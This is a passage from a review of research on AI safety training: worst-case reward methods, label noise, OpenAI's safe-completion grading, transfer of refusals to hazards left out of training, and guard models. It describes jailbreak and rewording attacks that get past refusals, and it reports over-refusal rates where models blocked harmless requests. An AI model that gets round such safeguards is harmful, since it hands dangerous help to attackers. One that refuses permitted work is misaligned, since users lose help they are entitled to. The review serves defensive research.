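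RePULSe searches for bad answers to the prompts it has, so it can't make up for missing prompts. A developer whose dataset has no prompts about radiological weapons still has to write some. The second model is also a hazard, because training makes it good at finding harmful answers. The researchers warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

### The worst 5% of ordinary prompts

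Training on the worst 5% of answers in ordinary traffic covers very few catastrophes. The worst 5% of a million answers is 50,000 answers. If one of the million prompts is a catastrophic request, it accounts for at most one of those 50,000. In WildChat, OpenAI's classifier flagged about 6% of user messages, mostly for sexual content, so common harms alone could fill the whole 5%.

A developer would need α to be about one in a million, and batches of at least a million answers, to isolate a one-in-a-million request. The range of the reward model's scores also limits the method. In the larger of the two main experiments by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, scores usually ranged from about −10 to 10. On such a scale, a catastrophic answer can't score ten thousand times worse than a rude one, even if its consequences would be that much worse.

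How a method groups its cases also affects how much weight rare hazards get. Chaudhary and colleagues rank answers across a whole batch of prompts, so a very dangerous prompt can at least displace milder ones. Liu and colleagues find the worst answers to each prompt separately and then average over prompts. This reduces rare bad answers to common prompts, but a rare prompt has no more influence than it would in ordinary training.

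CVaR would make more sense within a set of prompts about one severe hazard. If a developer has 2,000 varied prompts about chemical weapons, the worst 5% of answers are the ones that come closest to giving real help. None of these teams tested CVaR this way.

### One wrong label among ten

In the weighted dataset, each of the ten severe pairs carries a tenth of the total weight given to severe pairs. Annotators can easily mark the wrong answer as better when a hazard is technical, and one such error in a severe pair affects the weighted loss as much as 100 errors in ordinary pairs.

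Mistakes in the severity labels may be even more harmful. Suppose an automatic grader finds all ten severe pairs but also wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,990 as severe. About 100 ordinary pairs then get a weight of 100, and together they outweigh the real severe pairs ten to one. The classifier that Ji, Hong and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF found only 64% of severe pairs, so a developer who relied on it would also give no extra weight to about a third of them.

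Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse how wrong labels affect CVaR training. CVaR can multiply the weight of a case by up to 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. They study a learner that receives K comparisons, of which an adversary flips at most C. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner's total shortfall is at most proportional to:

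(d / κ) · √(K / α) + (d · C) / (κ · α)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ, unrelated to the κ above, reflects how strongly preferences respond to differences in reward. The part of the formula without C is the error from learning from limited data, and the part with C is the error from flipped labels. Moving from the plain average to the worst 5% multiplies the first part by √20, or about 4.5, and the second by 20. These are upper limits for a simplified setting, which Ni and Lai tested in simulations but not on language models. Still, they are a good reason to expect that the more a method concentrates on the worst cases, the more it needs clean labels.

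Their remedy is to give less weight to the comparisons the learner is most uncertain about, because a false label does the most damage there. For rare hazards, this would work against the aim of giving severe harms more weight. A pair about an unusual weapon differs from most of the data, so the remedy would tend to reduce its weight.

With so few severe pairs, checking them by hand is a better option. Having five specialists review each of ten pairs takes only 50 judgements. If the specialists can't agree on a pair, the developer should leave it out instead of giving it a weight of 100.

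### Who sets the weights

The researchers who build a method usually set the numbers, often without explaining what those numbers mean in terms of harm. Chittepu and colleagues set the required improvement at κ = 10 on a cost scale with no natural unit. Jiang and colleagues let a language model rank harms by severity, and acknowledge that its biases can carry over. *LEGEND* derives severity from distances inside a model. PKU-SafeRLHF has human labels, but they only rank harms.

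A more defensible weight would follow from the harm a developer expects in use:

weight = severity × (prevalence in use / share of the dataset)

The fraction corrects for how much the dataset overrepresents a category, and severity accounts for how much each failure matters. Suppose a common harm makes up one in 1,000 messages and 99.9% of the safety pairs, while a severe one makes up one in a million messages and 0.1% of the pairs. The dataset overrepresents both about a thousandfold, so the corrections cancel out. A weight of 100 on the severe pairs is then right if the developer considers the severe harm 100 times as bad as the common one.

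Writing the weight this way lets others dispute it. Specialists can estimate how much damage a successful attack would do, and outsiders can challenge how the developer compares different harms. The developer can also train with weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 and report how refusals of harmful and harmless prompts change. If the results vary greatly, the choice of weight deserves more scrutiny than the choice of training method. For catastrophic hazards, some developers may prefer to set a maximum failure rate for each category, which avoids having to state how many minor harms, such as insults, are as bad as one poisoning.

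A realistic estimate of severity may also produce a weight too large to use. If the severe harm is 10,000 times as bad as the common one, the ten severe pairs would carry 91% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall to about 12. Spreading the same total weight over 10,000 varied severe pairs would require a weight of only 10 on each and give an effective sample size of about 12,000. Most of the extra emphasis on the worst hazards therefore has to come from writing more pairs.

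## Grading answers by severity: OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method that scores each answer separately for safety and helpfulness instead of comparing two answers, and deducts more for serious violations. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares this method with refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the prompt whether to comply or decline.

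OpenAI illustrates what goes wrong with refusal training using a question about the electrical circuit that sets off a firework from a distance. Its earlier model o3 gave full specifications when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to light". GPT-5 declined to give specifications for the exercise version, but pointed to safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

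OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The policy used to be based on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions, and is now based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a working procedure. It should still decline if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

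### The supervised stage

Every safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and every category has a written specification of which answers are safe. The first stage of training uses example answers:

1. The pipeline attaches the specification to the prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which can also read the specification, removes examples with unsafe answers.
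4. The pipeline deletes the specification from the prompt, and the model in training learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

This procedure comes from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3, in which the model chose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training lets the model answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives. The general guidance is for content that is restricted but not forbidden.

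### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, mild violations. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

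Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car without the key. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for defeating the lock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General overview with one detail too many | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| How to find a locksmith and prove ownership | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplication, unlike the partly additive reward used with AgentDoG 1.5, prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation.

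However, the reward can't fall below zero, so it can't reflect how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary violation. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and the safety model fails to flag it as dangerous 70% of the time, while a careful answer reliably earns 0.6. The detailed answer earns 0.7 on average, so training favours it, whether it explains shoplifting or a nerve agent. If the nerve-agent answer scored −100 whenever it was flagged, its average would be −29.3. The method therefore grades severity mainly at the mild end of the scale, and doesn't give catastrophic harms the heavy weighting discussed in the previous section.

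### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The first was a controlled experiment with two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, and differed only in the type of safety training. The second compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

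The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose). The table shows how safe-completion training changed the results. Helpfulness scores run from 1 to 4 and include only safe answers.

| Prompt type | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
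|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

The controlled comparison is good evidence that the method makes answers to dual-use prompts safer. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could raise its grade from 1 to at least 2 just by adding safety advice to a bare refusal.

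Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. They rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. In the production comparison, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% for o3. The share rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, was 33% lower for the safe-completion model than for the refusal-trained model, and 50% lower for GPT-5 than for o3.

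### How harmful the remaining failures were

A reasoning model also graded how harmful each unsafe answer was, without seeing the policy. The four levels combine severity with likelihood:

- **Negligible:** the worst plausible harm is minor, or harm is extremely unlikely.
- **Low:** the worst harm is moderate, but unlikely.
- **Moderate:** the worst harm is moderate, with a real chance of happening.
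- **High:** the worst harm is severe, or moderate or severe harm is likely.

In both comparisons, safe-completion training shifted unsafe answers from the two upper severity levels towards the two lower ones. The clearest figures come from a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risk, most of which could draw out dangerous detail. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderate or high severity (11.0% and 3.7%), compared with 42.7% of o3's, a drop of about two-thirds. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its rate of seriously harmful answers per prompt fell even further.

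The 3.7% figure for high-severity answers is probably based on very few answers. Four answers to each prompt would make 2,480. If 5% of those (124) were unsafe, 3.7% of the unsafe answers would be about five.

The scale is also ambiguous for rare catastrophes. An answer with an extremely small chance of helping someone start a pandemic fits the description of "high" because the worst outcome is severe, but it also fits "negligible" because harm is extremely unlikely. A grader that emphasises likelihood could therefore rate the most serious failures as "negligible".

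In the controlled comparison on biology, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful than the refusal-trained one but no safer. Some or all of GPT-5's safety gain over o3 in biology may therefore come from other differences between the two models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also put safeguards around GPT-5 Thinking in addition to the training, because it had decided as a precaution to treat the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

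### Two-thirds of the prompts were "illicit"

Yuan and colleagues divide their safety prompts into four categories: illicit (67.13%), hate (13.65%), sensitive information (9.81%) and erotic (9.41%). These percentages seem to describe the 9,000 test prompts, in which case about 6,000 would be illicit. Yuan and colleagues don't report the mix of training prompts.

Fewer of these prompts are sexual than in WildChat's flagged messages, so a larger share concerns general wrongdoing. But the "illicit" category ranges from petty theft to cybercrime and biological or chemical weapons, so its large share doesn't show how many prompts cover the rarest hazards. If one illicit prompt in 1,000 concerned radiological weapons, the test would contain about six such prompts, too few to measure a failure rate. None of the four categories covers self-harm.

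The separate biology test partly fills this gap, since it has 620 biology prompts, far more than a random sample of that size would contain. Yuan and colleagues present no equivalent test for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they count cybersecurity under "illicit".

### Whether grading answers reduces the need for coverage

Yuan and colleagues claim that their method depends less on guessing the user's intent. They don't claim that it needs fewer hazard categories, but there is a reasonable argument that it does. People can disguise a request in many ways, but the information that would help them cause harm varies much less. A model that checks whether its own answer gives someone a working procedure could apply the same check to a prompt unlike any in its training data. Models that rely on alarming words in the prompt can't do this, as Golchin and Wetter showed by rewording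 requests.

The method still depends on how well the specifications, the safety model and the training prompts cover hazards. The specifications are written one category at a time, so a hazard that none of them describes may have no suitable rule. The safety model has to recognise dangerous content, which is hardest in technical fields. As with training on the worst cases, the model being trained gets no practice on hazards that are missing from the training prompts.

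Results for gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, suggest that the benefits vary by category. Gpt-5-main was significantly safer than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training. It was significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual failures to be mild. The models differ in other ways too, so the losses don't show that the method caused harm, but results under its one general rule were clearly uneven.

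### OpenAI still collects rare hazards

OpenAI's later practice is the strongest evidence that output grading doesn't replace coverage. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes biology training data that includes real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples, developed from threat scenarios chosen to cover many dangerous agents and high-risk procedures. OpenAI also added data where earlier models had refused too little or too much. To test the separate monitor that screens conversations, it wrote synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in real use, because traffic from hundreds of millions of users didn't provide all the examples it needed.

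OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same approach to biology data. The table combines both system cards' biology results without the additional safeguards.

| Model | Severe requests: safe answers | Dual-use requests: safe answers | Harmless requests: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
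| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Safer models still often refused more harmless requests. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused 30% of harmless requests. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of risky request, with only slightly more over-refusal. OpenAI had also strengthened its training against jailbreaks, so the gain can't be credited to safe-completion training alone. Some of the test prompts are synthetic and may resemble the training data more closely than an attacker's questions would.

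OpenAI has also gone back to basing answers partly on who is asking. It trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for high-risk situations, and lets vetted biology researchers see some information that it withholds from others. This makes sense because the same laboratory advice can be useful to a vaccine researcher and dangerous if an attacker has it, and you can't tell from the text of an answer which of them will use it.

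### Outside tests in 2026

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a larger gap. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts with system-level safeguards. Astra later refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts on the same test and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones.

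These refusal rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's safety rates. SecureBio's test counts an answer as a refusal only if it gives nothing of substance, so a useful but safe general answer counts against the model. But with the content filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol did occasionally give potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

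High-level answers can also be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. On dual-use prompts, 58% of high-level answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The prompts that drew high-level answers may have been riskier, but leaving out the steps evidently doesn't make an answer safe. An explanation of why a safeguard fails can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions.

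Small changes in wording still affected whether models answered safely. Across the 20 models, only 53% of the sets of reworded dual-use prompts drew safe answers every time. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score for answers that were both safe and helpful. When it gave an unsafe answer and was then shown the prompt again and asked how to respond, it often correctly answered that it should limit its help or refuse. Its failures therefore often came from not applying the rule while answering, and more training on similar prompts might reduce them.

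The skill may also be weak when a request includes an image. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images and text, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, averaging only 7.9%.

Uppaal and colleagues also compared their automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human annotators on a sample of answers from a Llama model. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the grader's scores averaged 0.71 lower than the humans' for dual-use prompts, but only 0.08 lower for benign and malicious ones. The annotators were computer science students, not weapons experts, and OpenAI uses different graders. Still, a reward model with a similar error would score some dangerous answers as acceptable during training, most often on the ambiguous requests that safe-completion training is meant to handle. Before training with such a grader, a developer should have specialists check its scores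 on answers about each severe hazard.

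## Refusal of hazards left out of training

If training a model on common harms also taught it to refuse rare ones, much of the work developers put into writing prompts about rare hazards would be unnecessary. Researchers can test whether it does by using a held-out hazard category, which is removed from the training data and used only for testing.

### Trained on harassment, tested on weapons

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026). They first taught Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse anything. They then trained copies of this helpful-only model on sets of 500 answers to ordinary requests and 500 safe answers to harmful ones. The harmful requests covered weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other harms for the "broad"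 copies, but only harassment or only illegal activity for the "narrow" copies.

The safe answers came from constitutional AI, a method in which a model corrects answers against a written list of principles:

1. The helpful-only model answers a harmful prompt. Asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, it listed 35 or more tactics.
2. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticises the answer in light of the principles and rewrites it.
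3. After three rounds, the final version becomes the training answer. For the co-worker prompt, one such answer declined and suggested taking real concerns through the proper channels and concentrating on one's own work.

The team wrote four such lists, or constitutions. Three follow schools of ethics, one each for judging actions by their consequences, by duties, and by the virtues they express. The fourth, "subordinate", instructs the model to serve human goals and set none of its own.

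Claude and Gemini each checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, since such prompts can mention weapons. They flagged two, which the team removed before choosing 500 from the rest. The same kind of check on 700 prompts about illegal activity found no misinformation.

The table shows the share of harmful answers to 42 chemical and biological prompts and 54 misinformation prompts from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Before safety training, the model answered harmfully 97.6% of the time on the chemical and biological prompts and 90.7% of the time on the misinformation prompts.

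| Constitution | Chemical and biological: trained on harassment only | Chemical and biological: broad training | Misinformation: trained on illegal activity only | Misinformation: broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 31.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Duties | 36.7% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Virtues | 44.3% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Subordinate | 44.3% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Average | 39.3% | 10.1% | 20.5% | 9.1% |

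Training on harassment alone achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in harmful answers that broad training achieved on chemical and biological prompts. On misinformation prompts, training on illegal activity alone achieved 86% of the reduction from broad training. That is a lot of transfer from 500 prompts about an unrelated harm. But the harassment-only models still gave harmful answers to more than 30% of chemical and biological prompts, which is about four times the rate of the broadly trained models and far too high for a severe hazard.

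The models trained only on illegal activity did even better on the chemical and biological prompts, giving harmful answers 4.8% to 14.3% of the time. They matched broad training, apparently without needing examples about weapons. However, the team had screened the illegal-activity prompts for misinformation, not for weapons or drugs, so some may have overlapped with the test prompts.

The ranking of the constitutions also changed. The one based on consequences did worst on chemical and biological hazards after broad training and best after harassment-only training. Del Pinal and colleagues cite reversals like this to argue that developers should measure how well a method extends to new hazards separately from how well it handles familiar ones. The advice is sound, but the test is too small to establish this reversal.

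### How much weight the result can bear

The 42 prompts yielded 210 answers per model, but five answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. A rough correction is:

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If r is 0.5, the 210 answers give as much information as 70 independent ones. An observed rate of 7.6% is then consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 16%, which includes the 13.8% for the constitution based on consequences. The team's significance tests treat all 210 answers as independent, so they overstate the certainty. The gap between an average of 10% and one of 39% is large enough to remain significant after this correction.

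The severity of the test prompts is less certain. The team prepared a separate set of 100 prompts labelled "chemical/biological", and the example they published from it is a question about where to buy party drugs. Refusing to help someone buy party drugs doesn't show that a model would refuse to help with a nerve agent. None of the published rates separates mild requests from catastrophic ones.

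The judge counted an answer as safe if it gave only general information with no actionable detail. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, may be too weak at chemistry to give that detail even when it complies, and the test also limited answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A more capable model that complied just as often could therefore have a higher failure rate.

The team trained on example answers instead of preference pairs. Half the training examples were harmless, which probably made the models less likely to refuse everything, but the team doesn't report testing for over-refusal. Some of the apparent transfer could come from models that had learned to refuse chemistry questions in general.

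The test is harsher than real practice in one respect, because few developers train on harassment alone. They more often cover a dozen categories and miss one. A model trained to refuse requests about fraud, bombs and hacking has more relevant examples to generalize from when it receives a request about a pathogen. The 39% is therefore probably a pessimistic estimate for a developer with a broad dataset and a single gap. However, it comes from a model with no earlier safety training, so it isn't an estimate for current commercial models.

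### Held-out tests with preference pairs

DPO may produce less transfer. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that found DPO safety training brittle and poor at handling prompts unlike those in the training data. Two experiments with DPO still found considerable transfer, but neither left a severe hazard out of training.

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes training a Llama model with about a billion parameters on preference pairs about attacks on demographic groups. The chosen answer in each pair was a refusal by Google's Gemini, and the rejected answer was harmful text that the Llama model had produced. When the researchers removed every prompt about Native Americans from training, the model's rate of resisting attacks on that group still rose from 32% to 73%, measured on about 2,000 prompts. In a parallel test, they held out a style of jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in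 a logical argument, and the model's rate of resisting it rose from 6% before training to 39% afterwards.

The first result is strong for a small model, but hateful text about one group closely resembles hateful text about another, and a request for a nerve agent has much less in common with either. The second result involves familiar harms in a new disguise, so it measures how well the model recognises difficult prompts, not whether it refuses new hazards.

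In an earlier experiment, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label each as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a question about how many detergent capsules would be fatal. Recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge. One Filipino example is a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group long excluded from schooling, shouldn't receive an education.

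The team had a model rephrase a sample of these prompts and generated two answers to each, and GPT-4 picked the better one. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Aya 23 on a mixture in which 15% of the examples were about safety. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were harmful in six languages after training on example answers and then DPO. The first row is calculated from the reductions the team reports.

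| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers: local prompts | Harmful answers: global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than the 66.2% from training on global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn something common to both kinds. That is reasonable, but the last row is hard to explain by coverage. A model trained on both kinds should do at least as well as one trained only on local harms, yet it did worse on both tests. The local examples may have been of higher quality, or the results may vary a good deal between training runs.

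The annotators also wrote global and local prompts from the same list of harm categories. A model trained only on local prompts could therefore have seen examples of hate speech, violence or self-harm set in a particular country. The experiment tests whether refusal transfers from one cultural setting to another, and provides little evidence about refusal in a harm category missing from training.

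The experiment allows a comparison between training on example answers alone and adding DPO. When the model was trained only on local harms, example answers alone reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 69.5%, and adding DPO raised the reduction to 77.8%. When it was trained only on global harms, harmful answers to local prompts fell by 56.7% with example answers alone and by 59.3% with DPO added. DPO didn't prevent transfer here, although the models that received it also had more training.

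GPT-4 also judged the answers, and it was more lenient than native speakers. On a sample that both rated, GPT-4 rated 14.4% of the DPO model's answers harmful, while native speakers rated 30.5% harmful. GPT-4's rate was also lower before safety training (30.8% against 56.7%), so the relative improvement is more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Why refusal carries over

Del Pinal and colleagues explain their result by proposing that a language model learns many characters from its initial training text and that later training selects one of them. On this account, training on five hundred considerate answers about harassment would bring out a considerate character, which would also decline to help with weapons.

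Training on harassment prompts alone changed more than how the models answered questions about harassment. The models were tested on about 360 statements of ethical belief, none of which resembled the training prompts. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the statements about duty. After the harassment training, the model with the duty-based constitution agreed with 96% of them, and the model with the constitution based on consequences agreed with 32%.

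This is weaker evidence about the refusals. The training answers often state their principles, for example that every person has "inviolable dignity", so the models may have learned to repeat those principles when asked about ethics. The duty-based model also moved furthest towards its own constitution after harassment-only training, but it wasn't the safest of the four on chemical and biological prompts.

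Other researchers have looked for a shared mechanism inside models. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to harmful answers in one category but little to ordinary tasks. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that had worked before. These weights made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

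The team tested for transfer between five categories of harm: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. When they found weights using one category and tested another, they left out prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights tied to malware still substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all other pairings gave similar results. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

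Harmful and ordinary abilities were more clearly separated in safety-trained models. In successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, the separation extended beyond refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. This is some evidence that preference training affects many kinds of harm together.

But the experiment concerns how models produce harmful text, and the same team found that refusal depends on largely different weights. Sharing weights across kinds of harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that refusals spread in the same way. The altered models also refused more requests overall, including some harmless questions about personal finance. None of the five categories covers only chemical or biological weapons.

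### Signals specific to one kind of harm

If all harms looked alike to a model, refusal should transfer completely. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, found that they don't look entirely alike. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 11 harm categories. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of closely matched prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The average difference in a model's internal state between the two halves is the category's harm signal, v. A mixed set of pairs from all 11 categories gives a general harm signal, and g is that signal scaled to length 1. What is specific to the category is then:

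category-specific part = v − (v · g) g

This subtracts the part of v that points in the direction of general harm. The researchers added the remainder to a model's internal state while the model processed a harmless instruction, and asked it whether the instruction could cause harm.

For hate and harassment (which also includes violence) and for adult content, this made all three models label harmless instructions as harmful much more often. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations, and weak or absent for the other five categories, which include malware and fraud. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

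Effects on refusal were less consistent. In the Qwen model, the part specific to hate and harassment raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless prompts. The part specific to illegal activity raised those judgements by 5.1 points, yet the model refused 7.1% of the prompts. A model can therefore judge a prompt harmful without refusing it, and how strongly judgement and refusal are linked depends on the category.

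These results suggest why training on harassment transferred poorly to weapons. Harassment has one of the strongest category-specific signals, so a model trained only on harassment could learn to refuse partly in response to that signal, which a request about a pathogen wouldn't trigger. This is a guess, since Park and colleagues didn't train any models to refuse. They also split weapons between "illegal activity" and "physical harm", so the size of any signal specific to chemical or biological weapons is unknown.

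Adding the signal specific to one category of harm at one stage of a model's processing usually strengthened the general harm signal at later stages. A model may therefore recognise some harms as harmful by first identifying their category, which would be less reliable for a category it has never learned to refuse.

### Guard models with missing topics

Guard models are simpler to test because they only have to label text as safe or unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guard with 86 million parameters on WildGuardMix, a labelled collection of safe and unsafe prompts. They then removed every training example about four randomly chosen topics and trained the guard again. The scores below are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

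| Topic | All topics in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard did as well or nearly as well on three topics when they were left out of training, but its F1 on copyright fell by 25 points, to 62.2. The way the dataset assigns topics suggests that each topic's test contains only unsafe prompts. If so, the guard caught about 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%.

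The most likely reason is that the other three topics resemble topics in the remaining data. WildGuardMix has a second misinformation topic, about false claims that cause material harm, and its examples of cyberattacks and hate speech probably share vocabulary with fraud and violence. A copyright request, such as one for the full text of a novel, resembles little else in the dataset, and nothing in its wording sounds dangerous. Del Pinal and colleagues also dropped copyright from their test because even their broadly trained models did badly on it.

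Copyright infringement is a mild harm, but requests involving some severe harms can also sound harmless. For example, a technical question about growing a microbe can read like coursework. A guard that scores 100 on unseen violence because violent prompts sound violent may do no better on the microbe question than it did on copyright. A developer could not detect this weakness from the average score over the four topics, which is 87.5.

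A guard can also flag prompts that fit no known category, which would show a developer where the taxonomy has a gap. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by deleting half the categories from the list given to a guard with each prompt. The guard then had to determine whether an unsafe text or image fitted any category still on the list. The paper's 7-billion-parameter guard had F1 scores between 57 and 68 across seven test sets. GPT-4o-mini scored between 32 and 57 and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 15 and 43, because both tended to assign unlisted risks to the remaining categories.

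Even the best of these scores is poor. If half the test items belonged to deleted categories, a guard that called everything unlisted would get an F1 of 67. ProGuard was also trained on this task, with data that included the kinds of harm later deleted from the list. The test therefore measures whether a guard can tell that a harm is missing from a list, which is easier than recognising a hazard absent from its training. If a developer uses such a model to sort prompts into categories, it will probably put new hazards in existing categories, where nobody will count them as new.

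### What a held-out test needs

None of these experiments shows how a broadly trained model would treat a severe hazard missing from its preference data. To show this, a test would need to leave out one hazard, keep all the others, and start from a model with no earlier training on that hazard.

The filter has to check the text of every prompt and answer, including those in the harmless half of the data, because a prompt labelled "illegal activity" can be about a toxin. Two models can also miss the same example, so people should check a sample of what the filter passes. If they read 300 prompts and find none about the hazard, the true share of such prompts could still be as high as 1%.

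The comparison model should be trained on the same number of safety examples, with the hazard included. Without that comparison, a drop from 98% to 39% looks like a success even when including the hazard would have achieved 10%. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The number of test prompts needed depends on what the test is meant to show. About 30 independent prompts per model are enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 40% four times out of five. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% equally often takes about 700 per model. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts like those in the test takes about 300 prompts with no failures.

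The test prompts also have to be severe. Specialists should grade the severity of each one before the test and judge whether the answers would help someone cause harm, and the researchers should report failure rates for each grade. They may have to keep the prompts for the worst hazards private, but they can still publish the failure rates and the number of prompts used to calculate them.

The test also has to measure over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a suitable design. It uses three sets of harmful prompts and three sets of harmless ones, and two of the harmless sets imitate the style of attacks. For a held-out chemical hazard, the harmless set should consist largely of chemistry questions.

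Researchers should also check that the answers make sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of models that became incoherent after fine-tuning, which made judgements of their safety unreliable. A judge may rate a garbled answer about a toxin as safe, even though the model did not refuse and a more capable one would have given a usable answer.

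The most useful addition would be to put the hazard back into training with 5, 20, 100 and 500 examples, and measure failures and over-refusal at each step. If 20 varied examples brought the failure rate down to the level of broad training, developers would have little excuse for leaving a rare hazard out. If the rate was still falling at 500, the handful of examples found in ordinary traffic would not be enough.

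## Images and text: SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V

Most of the datasets described so far contain only text. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so part of a dangerous request can be in a photograph, and a preference dataset for such a model has many more cases to cover.

### How the cases multiply

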